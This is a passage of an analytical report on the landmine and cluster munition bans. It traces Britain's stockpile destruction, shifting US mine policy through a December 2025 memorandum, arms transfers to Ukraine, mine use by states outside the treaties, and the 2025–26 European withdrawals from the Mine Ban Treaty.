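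Destroying the weapons took much longer than withdrawing them. By May 2008 Britain had probably destroyed less than a tenth of the submunitions it had given up the year before, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. Officials expected destroying the whole stock to cost £30 million to £40 million. The government later planned to finish by the end of 2013, almost five years before its deadline under the convention.

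The cluster munitions that the United States probably kept at its bases on British territory, including the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia, were a separate problem. Unlike Germany, which had no legal jurisdiction over the American bases on its soil, Britain was legally responsible for those on its territory. Without the hosting clause it had sought in Dublin, Britain risked breaking the convention if the weapons stayed.

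Officials in London responded by going further than the treaty text. They said Britain would ask the United States to remove its cluster munitions from British bases, according to Mail & Guardian's *US cluster bombs to be banned from UK* (2008). Caton (2008), a Labour member of Parliament, welcomed this in a motion on 3 June. If Britain enforced its ban on its own territory, the treaty would restrict where a non-member could keep its weapons.

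### Why Britain changed its position

Britain lost little military capability by giving up the weapons. *Goodbye, Cluster Munitions* (Smyth, 2008), written for the London defence institute RUSI, explains that NATO had bought them to stop massed Soviet tanks. By the 1990s, new armour could defeat many submunitions, and guided bombs could hit individual tanks. In the 1991 Gulf War, American F-111 aircraft destroyed an estimated 1,500 Iraqi tanks with laser-guided bombs. In 2008 some British defence officials conceded that the M85 and M73 submunitions were of little use against insurgents. Britain had also wanted to exempt shells containing two target-seeking submunitions from the ban, and the treaty allowed weapons of that kind.

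The low cost does not explain the timing. In August 2003, Ramsbotham and a retired air marshal told The Times in a letter, reproduced in *Ban Cluster Weapons*, that the armed forces no longer needed cluster munitions. The government kept its last two types for almost five more years.

The M85 study influenced Britain's decision mainly by weakening support in the negotiations for exempting self-destructing submunitions. As a result, Britain could no longer expect a treaty that allowed the M85, even though the study did not persuade the defence ministry. The study was not directly relevant to the M73, which Britain fought hardest to keep.

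Campaigners made it politically harder for Britain to resist a ban. In a YouGov poll of 2,115 adults in July 2007, 82% favoured one. The Cluster Munition Coalition's coordinator, Thomas Nash, later told Borrie that the campaign had expected reluctant European governments to move only under pressure from the talks and the press in Dublin, and this is largely what Britain did.

Gordon Brown's involvement probably determined the date of the decision. Only a week passed between his request for an assessment and his decision, too little time for new firing trials, so he almost certainly made a political judgement. By then he had to choose between signing a treaty that most of Britain's European allies were ready to accept and keeping two weapons of limited use. If the army had depended on them, the same pressure to sign might well have failed. Smyth thought that Britain would probably not regret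 the loss, but that states preparing for a major war would see the Dublin agreement as "military folly".

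## The United States outside both treaties

The United States is the best-documented state outside the two treaties, so it is a useful test of whether a treaty can change the conduct of a country it does not bind. On the public record, American forces used one anti-personnel mine between 1992 and 2025 and last used cluster munitions on a large scale in 2003. Over the same years, presidents repeatedly reversed official mine policy, and from 2023 the government supplied both weapons to Ukraine.

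### Landmine policy from Clinton to Biden

In 1996 President Clinton ended American use of persistent anti-personnel mines everywhere except the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). Self-destructing mines stayed in service. In 1998, the year after Clinton declined to sign the Mine Ban Treaty, his administration set a goal of joining it in 2006.

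George W. Bush's administration dropped that goal in February 2004, as Landmine Monitor's *United States Mine Ban Policy* records. The administration kept self-destructing mines for use anywhere, but promised to stop using any persistent mines, including antitank mines, after 2010.

Barack Obama's administration took almost five years to review the policy. In June 2014 it gave up producing or buying anti-personnel mines, and in September it gave up using them outside Korea. It also promised to destroy all stocks not needed to defend South Korea. Bromund (2022), in *The Biden Administration Is Wrong to Abandon Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, objects that Obama overruled his most senior officer, General Martin Dempsey, who had called the mines "an important tool" in March 2014. Congress later barred the Pentagon from destroying its stocks until it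 completed a study of landmine policy.

Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020. The White House said the policy could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage" in a war. Joe Biden, who had called Trump's decision "reckless" as a candidate, largely restored Obama's policy in June 2022.

| Date | President | Where US forces could use anti-personnel mines | Position on the treaty |
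|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 and 1998 | Clinton | Persistent mines only in Korea, self-destructing mines anywhere | Join in 2006 |
| February 2004 | Bush | Persistent mines only in Korea until 2010 and then nowhere, self-destructing mines anywhere | Rejected |
| June and September 2014 | Obama | Korea only | Join eventually |
| January 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines anywhere | Rejected |
| June 2022 | Biden | Korea only | Join eventually |
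| December 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines anywhere | No aim of joining |

Each change from 2004 onwards came after the presidency had passed to the other party. The policies were directives from the president or the Pentagon, so a successor could cancel them without asking Congress. Only the decision to give up persistent mines has survived every change of president since Bush.

### The memorandum of December 2025

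On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum replacing the Biden policy, which Trump had already rescinded. The memorandum sets interim rules and gives instructions for a permanent policy (Department of War, 2025). "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

Hegseth removed all geographic limits on the use of self-destructing mines and allowed the armed forces to develop and produce new ones. He also ended the routine destruction of stocks, so the services may now dispose only of inoperable or unsafe mines. Combatant commanders can authorise use in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and need only inform him afterwards.

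The interim rules keep several restrictions:

- Forces may not use persistent mines of any kind, and may keep only a small number for training in mine clearance.
- Every activated mine, whether soldiers lay it by hand or scatter it, must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it.
- Scattered anti-personnel mines must be detectable.
- Forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, record minefields and deal with the mines promptly after hostilities.
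- The department may transfer mines only as American law allows.

Most of these restrictions come from the CCW's amended mine protocol, which the United States ratified in 1999. The 30-day rule is stricter than the protocol, which sets that limit only for scattered mines. Hegseth therefore kept the protocol's rules, which bind the United States, and dropped those that Obama and Biden had taken from the Mine Ban Treaty.

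He asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), dated 3 April, still asked what the current policy was, and FCNL's guide *Understanding Landmines* describes the December memorandum as the policy in force. The delay makes little practical difference, because the interim rules apply until Hegseth signs new ones and already contain the main changes he wanted.

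### Use, production and stocks

American forces used 117,634 anti-personnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, most dropped from aircraft. The only confirmed use in the next three decades was a single munition that special operations troops laid in Afghanistan in 2002 while waiting for a helicopter. Soldiers in Afghanistan also used Claymores, which the Mine Ban Treaty permits when a soldier fires them by command.

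American companies last produced anti-personnel mines in 1997. Two later weapons, Spider and Scorpion, could have included a setting that let the victim trigger them. The Pentagon instead required a soldier's command to set them off, which kept both within the terms of the Ottawa treaty.

The armed services reported about 10.4 million anti-personnel mines in 2002, and the Pentagon announced in 2014 that it had just over 3 million, but the difference may not mean that most of the mines had been destroyed. A 2010 Pentagon document cited by Landmine Monitor lists 3.27 million mines in the active stock and another 7.2 million in other accounts, most of them apparently awaiting destruction, for a total of about 10.5 million. If the 2002 and 2010 counts cover the same categories, the services had reclassified most of their mines by 2010 and destroyed very few. In April 2022 an official still put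 the stock at about 3 million, eight years after Obama had promised to destroy the mines not needed for Korea.

The United States has also been the largest funder of mine clearance. Bromund writes that it spent more than $4.2 billion in over 100 countries between 1993 and 2022 on clearing mines and destroying conventional weapons, and argues that this has helped civilians more than the treaty has. Clearance money saves lives, but a country can provide it without keeping mines, as many treaty members do. The funding has also become less secure. In February 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, which disrupted the clearance of cluster munition remnants in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. It later cancelled grants, which reduced clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Hegseth nevertheless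 promised in his memorandum that the country would "remain a global leader" in clearance.

### The mines sent to Ukraine

On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would give Ukraine anti-personnel mines. It agreed to a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Baldor (2024) explains in *The US is sending antipersonnel land mines to Ukraine* that the United States had supplied antitank mines throughout the war, but Russia was now attacking more often in small groups of infantry than in armoured vehicles.

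The administration limited the transfer to self-destructing mines. State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said they would become inert within two weeks, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the two governments had discussed how Ukraine would use them, according to a Landmine Monitor (2024) briefing.

Assessments of how safe such mines are rely on the Pentagon's own figures. In 2020 it put the chance that a mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in a million, The Washington Times (2020) reported. The Stimson Center objects that the mines are nearly 30 years old and that nobody can predict how often they will now fail. Age may be more likely to disable the mines than to keep them dangerous, because a mine with a dead battery cannot fire. Clearance teams must still treat each one as live.

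The transfer to Ukraine contradicted Biden's 2022 policy, which allowed exports only for mine detection, clearance or destruction. The policy also committed the United States not to help anyone outside Korea do what the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits, and Ukraine was a member of that treaty. Officials called the transfer a "limited exception", according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

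The administration does not appear to have publicly stated a specific legal basis for the transfers. It may not have needed to override any export ban, since the 1992 moratorium had almost certainly lapsed in 2014 and a president can make exceptions to his own policy. It is unclear whether Trump has continued the transfers.

### Cluster munitions since 2008

A 2008 Pentagon policy required American forces to stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1% after 2018. In 2017, under Trump, the Pentagon postponed that deadline indefinitely, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). Biden left the 2017 policy in place. American forces have not used cluster munitions since a strike in Yemen in 2009, but have kept large stocks.

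Between July 2023 and October 2024 Biden approved at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine without disclosing the quantities. He bypassed Congress's 1% limit on exports by using the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president provide such aid after determining that it is "vital" to American security and notifying Congress, as Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) explains.

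Some of the weapons reached Ukraine through Germany, a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Basmaci and Ramming Chappell argue in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that Germany broke the convention by letting them through.

Another transfer may follow. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye pass on old American-designed weapons to Ukraine:

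| Weapon | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M39 ATACMS missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 |
| M509A1 artillery shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 |

The US Army stopped using the artillery shells in 1994, when it retired the guns that fired them. At a failure rate of 5%, firing the whole consignment would leave about half a million duds, and the real rate for shells this old could be higher. In its notice for the missiles, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the State Department points out that Ukraine already has weapons of the same or a similar type. Congress did not formally object within the 15 days allowed, and negotiations over the sale were continuing, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

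The Pentagon has also started buying cluster munitions for its own forces, after almost two decades without a purchase. On 30 September 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a 155 mm artillery shell called the XM1208. In December the Army began looking for American manufacturers that could make 30,000 of the shells a year.

Each XM1208 releases nine submunitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten, but only if each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms and can find its own target. A German shell of the same calibre has room for only two submunitions of that kind, so the XM1208 almost certainly does not qualify for the exemption. It may well meet the Pentagon's 1% standard, although Responsible Statecraft reports that nobody has disclosed its failure rate in combat. If it meets the standard,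 the purchase fits the 2008 policy, under which the armed forces were to replace unreliable cluster munitions with better ones.

In December 2025, the United States for the first time voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

### The 2026 war with Iran

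The United States almost certainly scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, but the known photographs show antitank mines, which neither treaty bans. Four munitions experts told the Washington Post that these were American BLU-91/B mines. They lay in a village outside Shiraz, about three miles from a ballistic missile site. The United States was the only party to the war known to have this type of mine. The Post's article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026), suggests the mines were meant to obstruct mobile missile launchers. Iranian state media reported at least one death. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment, and CBS News could not independently verify the images.

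The mines come from the Gator system, whose standard Air Force bomb holds 72 antitank and 22 anti-personnel mines. No photograph showed an anti-personnel mine, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because a journalist who visited the village said he had seen only four mines. If those four were a random sample from a standard bomb, there would be about a one in three chance that all of them were antitank mines.

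*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (The National, 2026) reports that researchers for the Cluster Munition Monitor recorded allegations that Israel, the United States or both had used cluster munitions in Iran, but could not verify them. Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions at Israel. On 17 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned them as an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition", although the United States was also buying and stockpiling cluster munitions.

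There is thus no confirmed American use of either banned weapon in the war.

### Why the restraint lasted

The United States has probably limited its use of landmines mostly because it lacked a military need for them. In 2021 a Pentagon spokesman called landmines a vital tool, particularly against "substantial and potentially overwhelming enemy forces in the early stages of combat", Janes reported. The United States faced no such forces in its wars between 1991 and 2025. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops were mostly advancing or patrolling, and mines would have been in their way.

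Experts know of no case in which American forces scattered antitank mines in a conflict between 1991 and 2026, although the Mine Ban Treaty covers only anti-personnel mines. This suggests that the treaty was not the main restraint on American use of anti-personnel mines. The comparison is imperfect because many American antitank mines come packed with anti-personnel mines, so reluctance to use one kind could have limited use of the other.

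The dates also suggest that the treaties were not the main cause. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale six years before the Mine Ban Treaty, and cluster munitions five years before the Convention on Cluster Munitions. However, public criticism of both weapons had begun earlier, so stigma could have influenced commanders before there was a treaty.

Domestic law explains the US record on exports better than the record on use. From 2004 to 2014, and again from 2020 to 2022, commanders could use self-destructing mines outside Korea but are not known to have done so. Neither statute nor written policy explains this. The wording of the law does seem to have affected exports. The landmine moratorium allowed no presidential waiver, and landmine exports stayed close to zero while it was in force, whereas Biden bypassed the restrictions on cluster munitions at least seven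 times. The comparison is imperfect because the landmine law lapsed before any ally in a major war asked for mines.

The Mine Ban Treaty's influence is easier to see in how the United States acted. Obama and Biden took their landmine rules for outside Korea largely from the treaty's text. Biden sent Ukraine cluster munitions 17 months after Russia's full-scale invasion, but waited another 16 months to send anti-personnel mines, and then sent only self-destructing ones. Democratic politics may explain part of this, but the legislators and campaigners who pressed both presidents were asking them to join the treaty, and would have had no agreed standard to demand without it.

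Pressure from allies had less effect. The European Union and several European governments criticised Trump's landmine policy in 2020, but he kept it. Germany let the United States send cluster munitions to Ukraine across its territory.

The war with Iran could help distinguish between these explanations better than the earlier record does, because American forces had a use for mines and US policy allowed self-destructing mines of both kinds, antitank and anti-personnel. If investigators establish that the Gator bombs held only antitank mines, someone may have chosen to leave out the anti-personnel mines that the Ottawa treaty bans. Unless there was a technical reason for that choice, it would be the strongest evidence yet that the treaty restrains the United States in battle. If investigators find anti-personnel mines near Shiraz, the restraint ended once the mines were useful. The apparent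 absence of American cluster strikes is harder to interpret, since guided bombs may have suited the targets better.

Whether the Pentagon builds new anti-personnel mines will be another test. In 2014 it expected its existing mines to start failing in about ten years and to be unusable ten years after that, as their batteries age. Since December 2025 it has been free to build replacements. If it lets the stock expire while preparing for a major war, lack of need will no longer be a convincing explanation. Its purchase of new cluster munitions suggests that stigma alone would not stop it from building new mines.

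## How other non-members have behaved

In November 2025, 31 states were outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States. Since then, five European members have left and Lebanon has joined. The Mines Advisory Group's summary, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), puts membership at 162, which leaves 35 states outside. Non-members have almost stopped trading anti-personnel mines, and a few have stopped making them. But Russia and Myanmar have laid mines on a very large scale.

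Most of the evidence comes from Landmine Monitor, whose researchers rely on public information, including photographs that soldiers post online. They can miss a government that lays mines in a closed border zone, so their count of mine users is a minimum.

### Use by governments

The number of governments that the Monitor recorded laying mines fell and then rose. Human Rights Watch (2011) reported that at least three governments had laid new mines, and called such use "the exception and not the norm". Landmine Monitor (2019) and Landmine Monitor (2020) each recorded only Myanmar. The 2025 edition, by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded four non-members (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea) and one member, Ukraine.

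The table gives the 2025 edition's findings on production and on use between mid-2024 and October 2025. The last column shows votes on the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution supporting the treaty.

| Non-member | New use by government forces | Production | 2024 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Extensive, in Ukraine | Active | Against |
| Myanmar | Extensive, at home | Active | In favour |
| Iran | Reported on two borders | Not ruled out | Abstained |
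| North Korea | Reported on two borders | Not ruled out | Abstained |
| India | None recorded | Active | Abstained |
| South Korea | None recorded | Active | Abstained |
| Pakistan | None recorded | Not ruled out | Abstained |
| China | None recorded | Not ruled out | Neither abstained nor opposed |
| Singapore | None recorded | Not ruled out | In favour |
| Egypt, Israel | None recorded | Stopped | Abstained |

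Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began reporting in 1999. In 2019 a defence ministry official told the Monitor's researchers that small units mined the ground around their camps and that the army mined infrastructure such as microwave towers. Use has grown since the military coup of February 2021. Armed groups captured army mines every month from January 2022 to August 2025, in virtually every part of the country. Soldiers have also forced civilians to walk ahead of them through mined areas. A co-author of the 2026 edition told the Associated Press that almost two thirds of Myanmar's townships now have some contamination. The army lays mines made in Myanmar, so the decline of the international mine trade has done little to restrain it.

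Russia's record shows that a period without recorded mine use is weak evidence of future restraint. The Monitor recorded no new Russian use in its 2019 and 2020 editions. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russian forces laid at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine there, in the most widespread use anywhere for decades. Many were Soviet designs, but markings on one canister of POM-3 mines, which are triggered by ground vibrations, indicate that it was made in 2021. Russian drones have also dropped small blast mines on residential areas in Kherson. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the situation unprecedented because a non-member was using mines on the territory of a member.

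North Korea and Iran have used mines largely to control who crosses their borders. According to South Korean officials and press reports, North Korean soldiers began laying mines near a cross-border railway in December 2023. They then mined three roads through the demilitarised zone, continuing even after explosions killed or injured some of them. The Korean branch of the campaign against landmines reports that North Korea has also laid new mines on the Chinese border to stop defectors and smugglers. As an adversary, South Korea has an interest in publicising such reports, but a Chinese border official also warned of drifting North Korean mines after floods in August 2024.

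The evidence on Iran is weaker. Residents and human rights groups say that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps has placed unmarked mines along the borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan. The victims include farmers and people carrying fuel. The explosions often happened in places they visited regularly, which suggests that the mines were new, but the Monitor could not establish exactly when they were laid.

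China and India have kept the option of using mines but have not used them recently. India's army faces Maoist insurgents who lay improvised mines, but the Monitor recorded no new mine-laying by the army. India mined its border with Pakistan during the military standoff of 2001 and 2002, when war seemed close. China has not fought a war since the treaty came into force, so it has not had to decide whether using mines is worth the harm to its reputation.

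Lebanon is the main recent example of a state moving the other way. It joined sometime in the year after November 2025, following the Marshall Islands and Tonga earlier in 2025. The three were the first to join since Palestine and Sri Lanka in December 2017. Laos has not joined, but in November 2024 it promised to report voluntarily on its mines, which it had last done in 2011. Lebanon and Laos both have land that earlier wars left dangerous, and members in that position have a right to seek help with clearance. The two Pacific states had little use for mines. The new members are therefore not evidence that a government that expects to need mines can be persuaded to join.

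### Armed groups

Rebel groups and militias cannot join the treaty, but since 1997 at least 70 have promised to stop using anti-personnel mines. Forty-eight of them signed a pledge organised by Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation. The exact total is uncertain because groups split, disband or become part of a state. The Monitor found no new promises between January 2024 and October 2025.

During roughly the same period, armed groups used mines in ten member states and in three non-members, India, Myanmar and Pakistan. Human Rights Watch had named only five countries in 2023, but comparing the two totals is unreliable because the later one includes many poorly documented cases in and around the Sahel. Records are better in Colombia, where the government's database lists 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, 13% more than in 2023. The government attributes 708 of them to dissidents from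 the FARC, the guerrilla army that made peace in 2016. In Pakistan, a local campaign group counted five mine incidents in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 43 in 2024.

Many of these groups make their own mines from local materials. Closing factories and ending exports make it harder for them to get manufactured mines but cannot stop them from building improvised ones.

### Production and stockpiles

More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time, and as many as 40 have stopped. Thirty-six of those are members, so the treaty requires them to stop. The other four are Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Twelve non-members remain on the Monitor's list of producers: Armenia, China, Cuba, India, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam.

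The Monitor's list overstates how many states are making mines. It includes any past producer that has not promised to stop for good, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing mines now. Singapore is on the list although its only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had stopped making them. The United States has moved on and off the list with changes of president. The Monitor removed it in 2014, restored it in 2020 and removed it again in 2022. Under the same rule, the Pentagon's December 2025 memorandum, which allows new production, would put it back.

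The Ottawa treaty probably helped to reduce production even among non-members, because it took away foreign customers. A company in a non-member state cannot lawfully sell anti-personnel mines to a member's army, so it depends mainly on its own government. Russia and Myanmar have wars to supply, and India and South Korea have large armies and hostile neighbours, but a smaller producer has less commercial reason to keep a factory open. This effect does not depend on the producer's government accepting the norm against mines. It is hard to measure because demand might also have fallen as armies bought other weapons.

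Far less is known about non-members' stockpiles. Ninety-four members have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Members must report what they hold, but the treaty cannot require non-members to do so. A UN human rights office statement reprinted by YubaNet (2026) estimates only that states still have millions of mines, without separating members from non-members. Even in the American figures, it is unclear whether a large fall reflected destruction or reclassification. So there is no good basis for saying the treaty has reduced non-members' stocks.

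### Trade

Of the treaty's rules, non-members have come closest to following the ban on exports. In a statement released by Human Rights Watch (2024), an editor of the Monitor credited the treaty with "the virtual end to transfers" of anti-personnel mines. Trade had already almost stopped by the mid-1990s, when many exporters adopted moratoria, so the treaty cannot have started this change. It probably made the change last. A moratorium can expire, as the American one did, but the treaty closed most of the market, and 166 of the world's 197 states were members by 2025.

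Non-members also gave up little by restraining trade, since their own armies could keep the weapon. The taboo on trade is real but may be weakening. In 2024 the United States supplied mines to an ally at war that needed them. Iran has recently advertised fragmentation mines for export, although the Monitor does not report any sale. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch listed new acquisition, use and production of mines among the causes of the previous year's casualties.

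### Votes at the United Nations

Every year since 1997 non-members have had a chance to state their position when the General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 142 | 0 | 18 |
| 1999 | 139 | 0 | 20 |
| 2007 | 164 | 0 | 18 |
| 2022 | 167 | 0 | 17 |
| 2023 | 170 | 1 | 16 |
| 2024 | 173 | 1 | 14 |

The 15 states that abstained or voted against in 2024 were all non-members, and five UN members did not vote. Since 33 states were then outside the treaty, at least 13 of them must have voted in favour. China abstained on the 1996 resolution that called for a ban, but no longer abstains. Thirteen states, including India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and the United States, abstained year after year. Russia was also in this group, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against.

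Several abstainers say they support the treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs. Egypt and Iran also object that governments negotiated it outside the United Nations. Singapore votes in favour, but argues that a blanket ban may be counterproductive and that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence.

These votes are poor evidence of what an army will do. Myanmar has voted in favour since 2022 while its army has laid more mines. This is less contradictory than it seems, because the ambassador who cast those votes was loyal to the civilian government the army had overthrown.

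### Whether the ban binds everyone

Unlike a treaty, a rule of customary international law can bind states that never formally agreed to it. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to. A state that openly and consistently objects while the rule is forming can usually exempt itself.

Supporters of a customary ban on anti-personnel mines can point to the treaty's large membership, the votes in the General Assembly and the reaction to Russia's conduct. Ukraine and at least 46 other countries have condemned or expressed concern about Russian mine use since March 2022. They include three non-members: Georgia, South Korea and the United States.

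However, governments can condemn a practice without calling it illegal. In November 2024 Ukraine submitted a paper on behalf of 45 other delegations, accusing Russia of breaking the CCW and its protocols, which Russia has accepted. Those rules limit how armies use mines but don't ban them. If the governments had thought that a general ban already bound Russia, they could have accused it of breaking that ban.

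The withdrawals of 2025 also make it harder to argue that customary law bans anti-personnel mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will produce the mines once they are outside the treaty. If customary law already banned the weapon, leaving would not free them to do so. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law found no general ban, only duties such as taking particular care to limit the mines' indiscriminate effects. Events since then have hardly strengthened the case for a ban. Even if one existed, consistent objectors such as India and the United States would probably be exempt.

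Iran, North Korea and Syria have not accepted even the CCW's rules on mines, so customary international law matters most for them. It forbids them to attack civilians or use weapons indiscriminately, but it probably does not forbid them to own or lay anti-personnel mines.

### Separating restraint from lack of need

The Monitor wrote in 2019 and 2020 that most of the 33 states then outside the treaty followed its key provisions anyway. This may be true, but it is weak evidence of the treaty's influence, because most states are not fighting a war in which they would want mines. Suppose the treaty had no effect on non-members, and four of the 33 had a use for mines in a given year. All four would lay them, but the other 29, or 88%, would still appear to comply.

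The same problem affects comparisons between members and non-members. Governments that could easily do without mines were more likely to join, so members would probably have used fewer mines even without a treaty. A state with peaceful borders can also easily praise the ban because it has little need for mines, and its praise then looks like a reason for not using them.

Non-members that had a clear use for mines showed less restraint than non-members as a whole. Russia and Myanmar used them heavily, and North Korea and Iran apparently used them to close borders. Israel may be an exception. It fought in Gaza and Lebanon during the period that the 2025 edition covers, and the Monitor recorded no new Israeli use. But Israeli troops were often advancing, and mines are less useful to an attacker, as in the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

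Case studies can show governments' reasoning in more detail than a count of users can. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower uses case studies of the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court to argue that a treaty can change ideas of legitimate conduct even when the great powers oppose it. The abstainers' statements fit this argument, since abstainers endorse the treaty's purpose and defend their own position as an exception. But the book came out five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which showed that such statements may have little effect on what governments do in a major war.

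The treaty may still discourage governments from using mines when the military benefit is small, though this effect would be hard to detect. The record gives no good reason to think it can stop a non-member that believes mines will help it win or survive a war.

### Cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions appears to restrain non-members less than the Ottawa treaty does, and it has fewer members. Human Rights Watch counts 124 countries, a figure that probably includes some that have signed but not ratified.

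Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the start of its invasion. Ukraine, also outside this convention, has used them. A UN commission of inquiry found that Ukrainian forces had probably fired them at Izium in 2022, while Russia held the city. Iran fired them at Israel in the 2026 war. Allegations that Israel used them in Iran remain unconfirmed. Israel's heavy use in Lebanon in 2006 came before the convention existed, so it is not evidence of whether the convention has changed Israeli conduct.

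Non-members also trade cluster munitions much more openly than anti-personnel mines. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times, and Türkiye has proposed to send more. Because states outside the convention use and trade these weapons so much, the argument for a customary ban on them is weaker than it is for mines.

Israel has joined neither treaty. It has stopped producing anti-personnel mines, but an Israeli state-owned company is selling a new cluster shell to the US Army. A likely reason for the difference is that cluster munitions still have a major buyer and a role in the artillery battles that armies are preparing for.

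## Five European withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

Between March 2025 and February 2026, five European governments left one or both treaties, citing the threat from Russia, which has joined neither and uses both landmines and cluster munitions in Ukraine. Their departures test whether states will stay in a ban when a likely enemy outside it is using the weapon. Because Ukraine was already at war, it could not lawfully leave the Mine Ban Treaty, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

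### The sequence

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, after the required six months' notice. It was the first country to leave either treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that convention.

On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well, and on 1 April Finland's prime minister announced that his country intended to leave too. Latvia's parliament was the first to approve an exit, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. The Finnish and Polish parliaments voted in June. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the approval process in all five countries "formal, but rushed". The last parliamentary vote came just over three months after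 the ministers' statement.

| State | Government's announcement | Notice to the UN | End of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 1 April 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 18 March 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

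All five had publicly supported the treaty until shortly before they left. They voted for the annual UN resolution supporting it and condemned Russia's use of mines. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in October 2024 in urging every state to join the treaty "without delay". Less than six months later, Finland's prime minister announced that the country was preparing to leave.

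### The case for leaving

The four defence ministers said security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat, but leaving would let it prepare for change in more ways. In these statements, the five ministers argued for having the option to use mines but did not say where or how their armies would use them.

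The long-standing military argument for mines is that they delay attackers and channel them into the defenders' fire. This helps most when a small army has a long border to hold. Finland has more than 1,300 kilometres of border with Russia, and the Baltic states would have to hold out until NATO reinforcements arrived. In 1997 President Clinton made much the same case for keeping mines in Korea.

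The other argument is that the treaty restricts only one side. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Russian minefields slow Ukrainian counter-attacks, while the treaty forbids Ukraine to slow Russian infantry in the same way. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that mines would be worth having. A defender's mines do not clear the enemy's, so their value still depends on how well they stop an attack.

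### Doubts about military value

Some of the strongest evidence against the exits came from the leavers' own armed forces. In January 2024 Latvia's army assessed the question and advised against withdrawal. Its commander, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, gave three reasons:

- Mines add only a little to other barriers.
- They are not effective against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units.
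- Watching minefields around the clock would take many people in peacetime.

He added that modern weapons could achieve the same or greater effect. In December 2024 Estonia's commander, Major General Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave the treaty in order to defend the country. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical and necessary capability.

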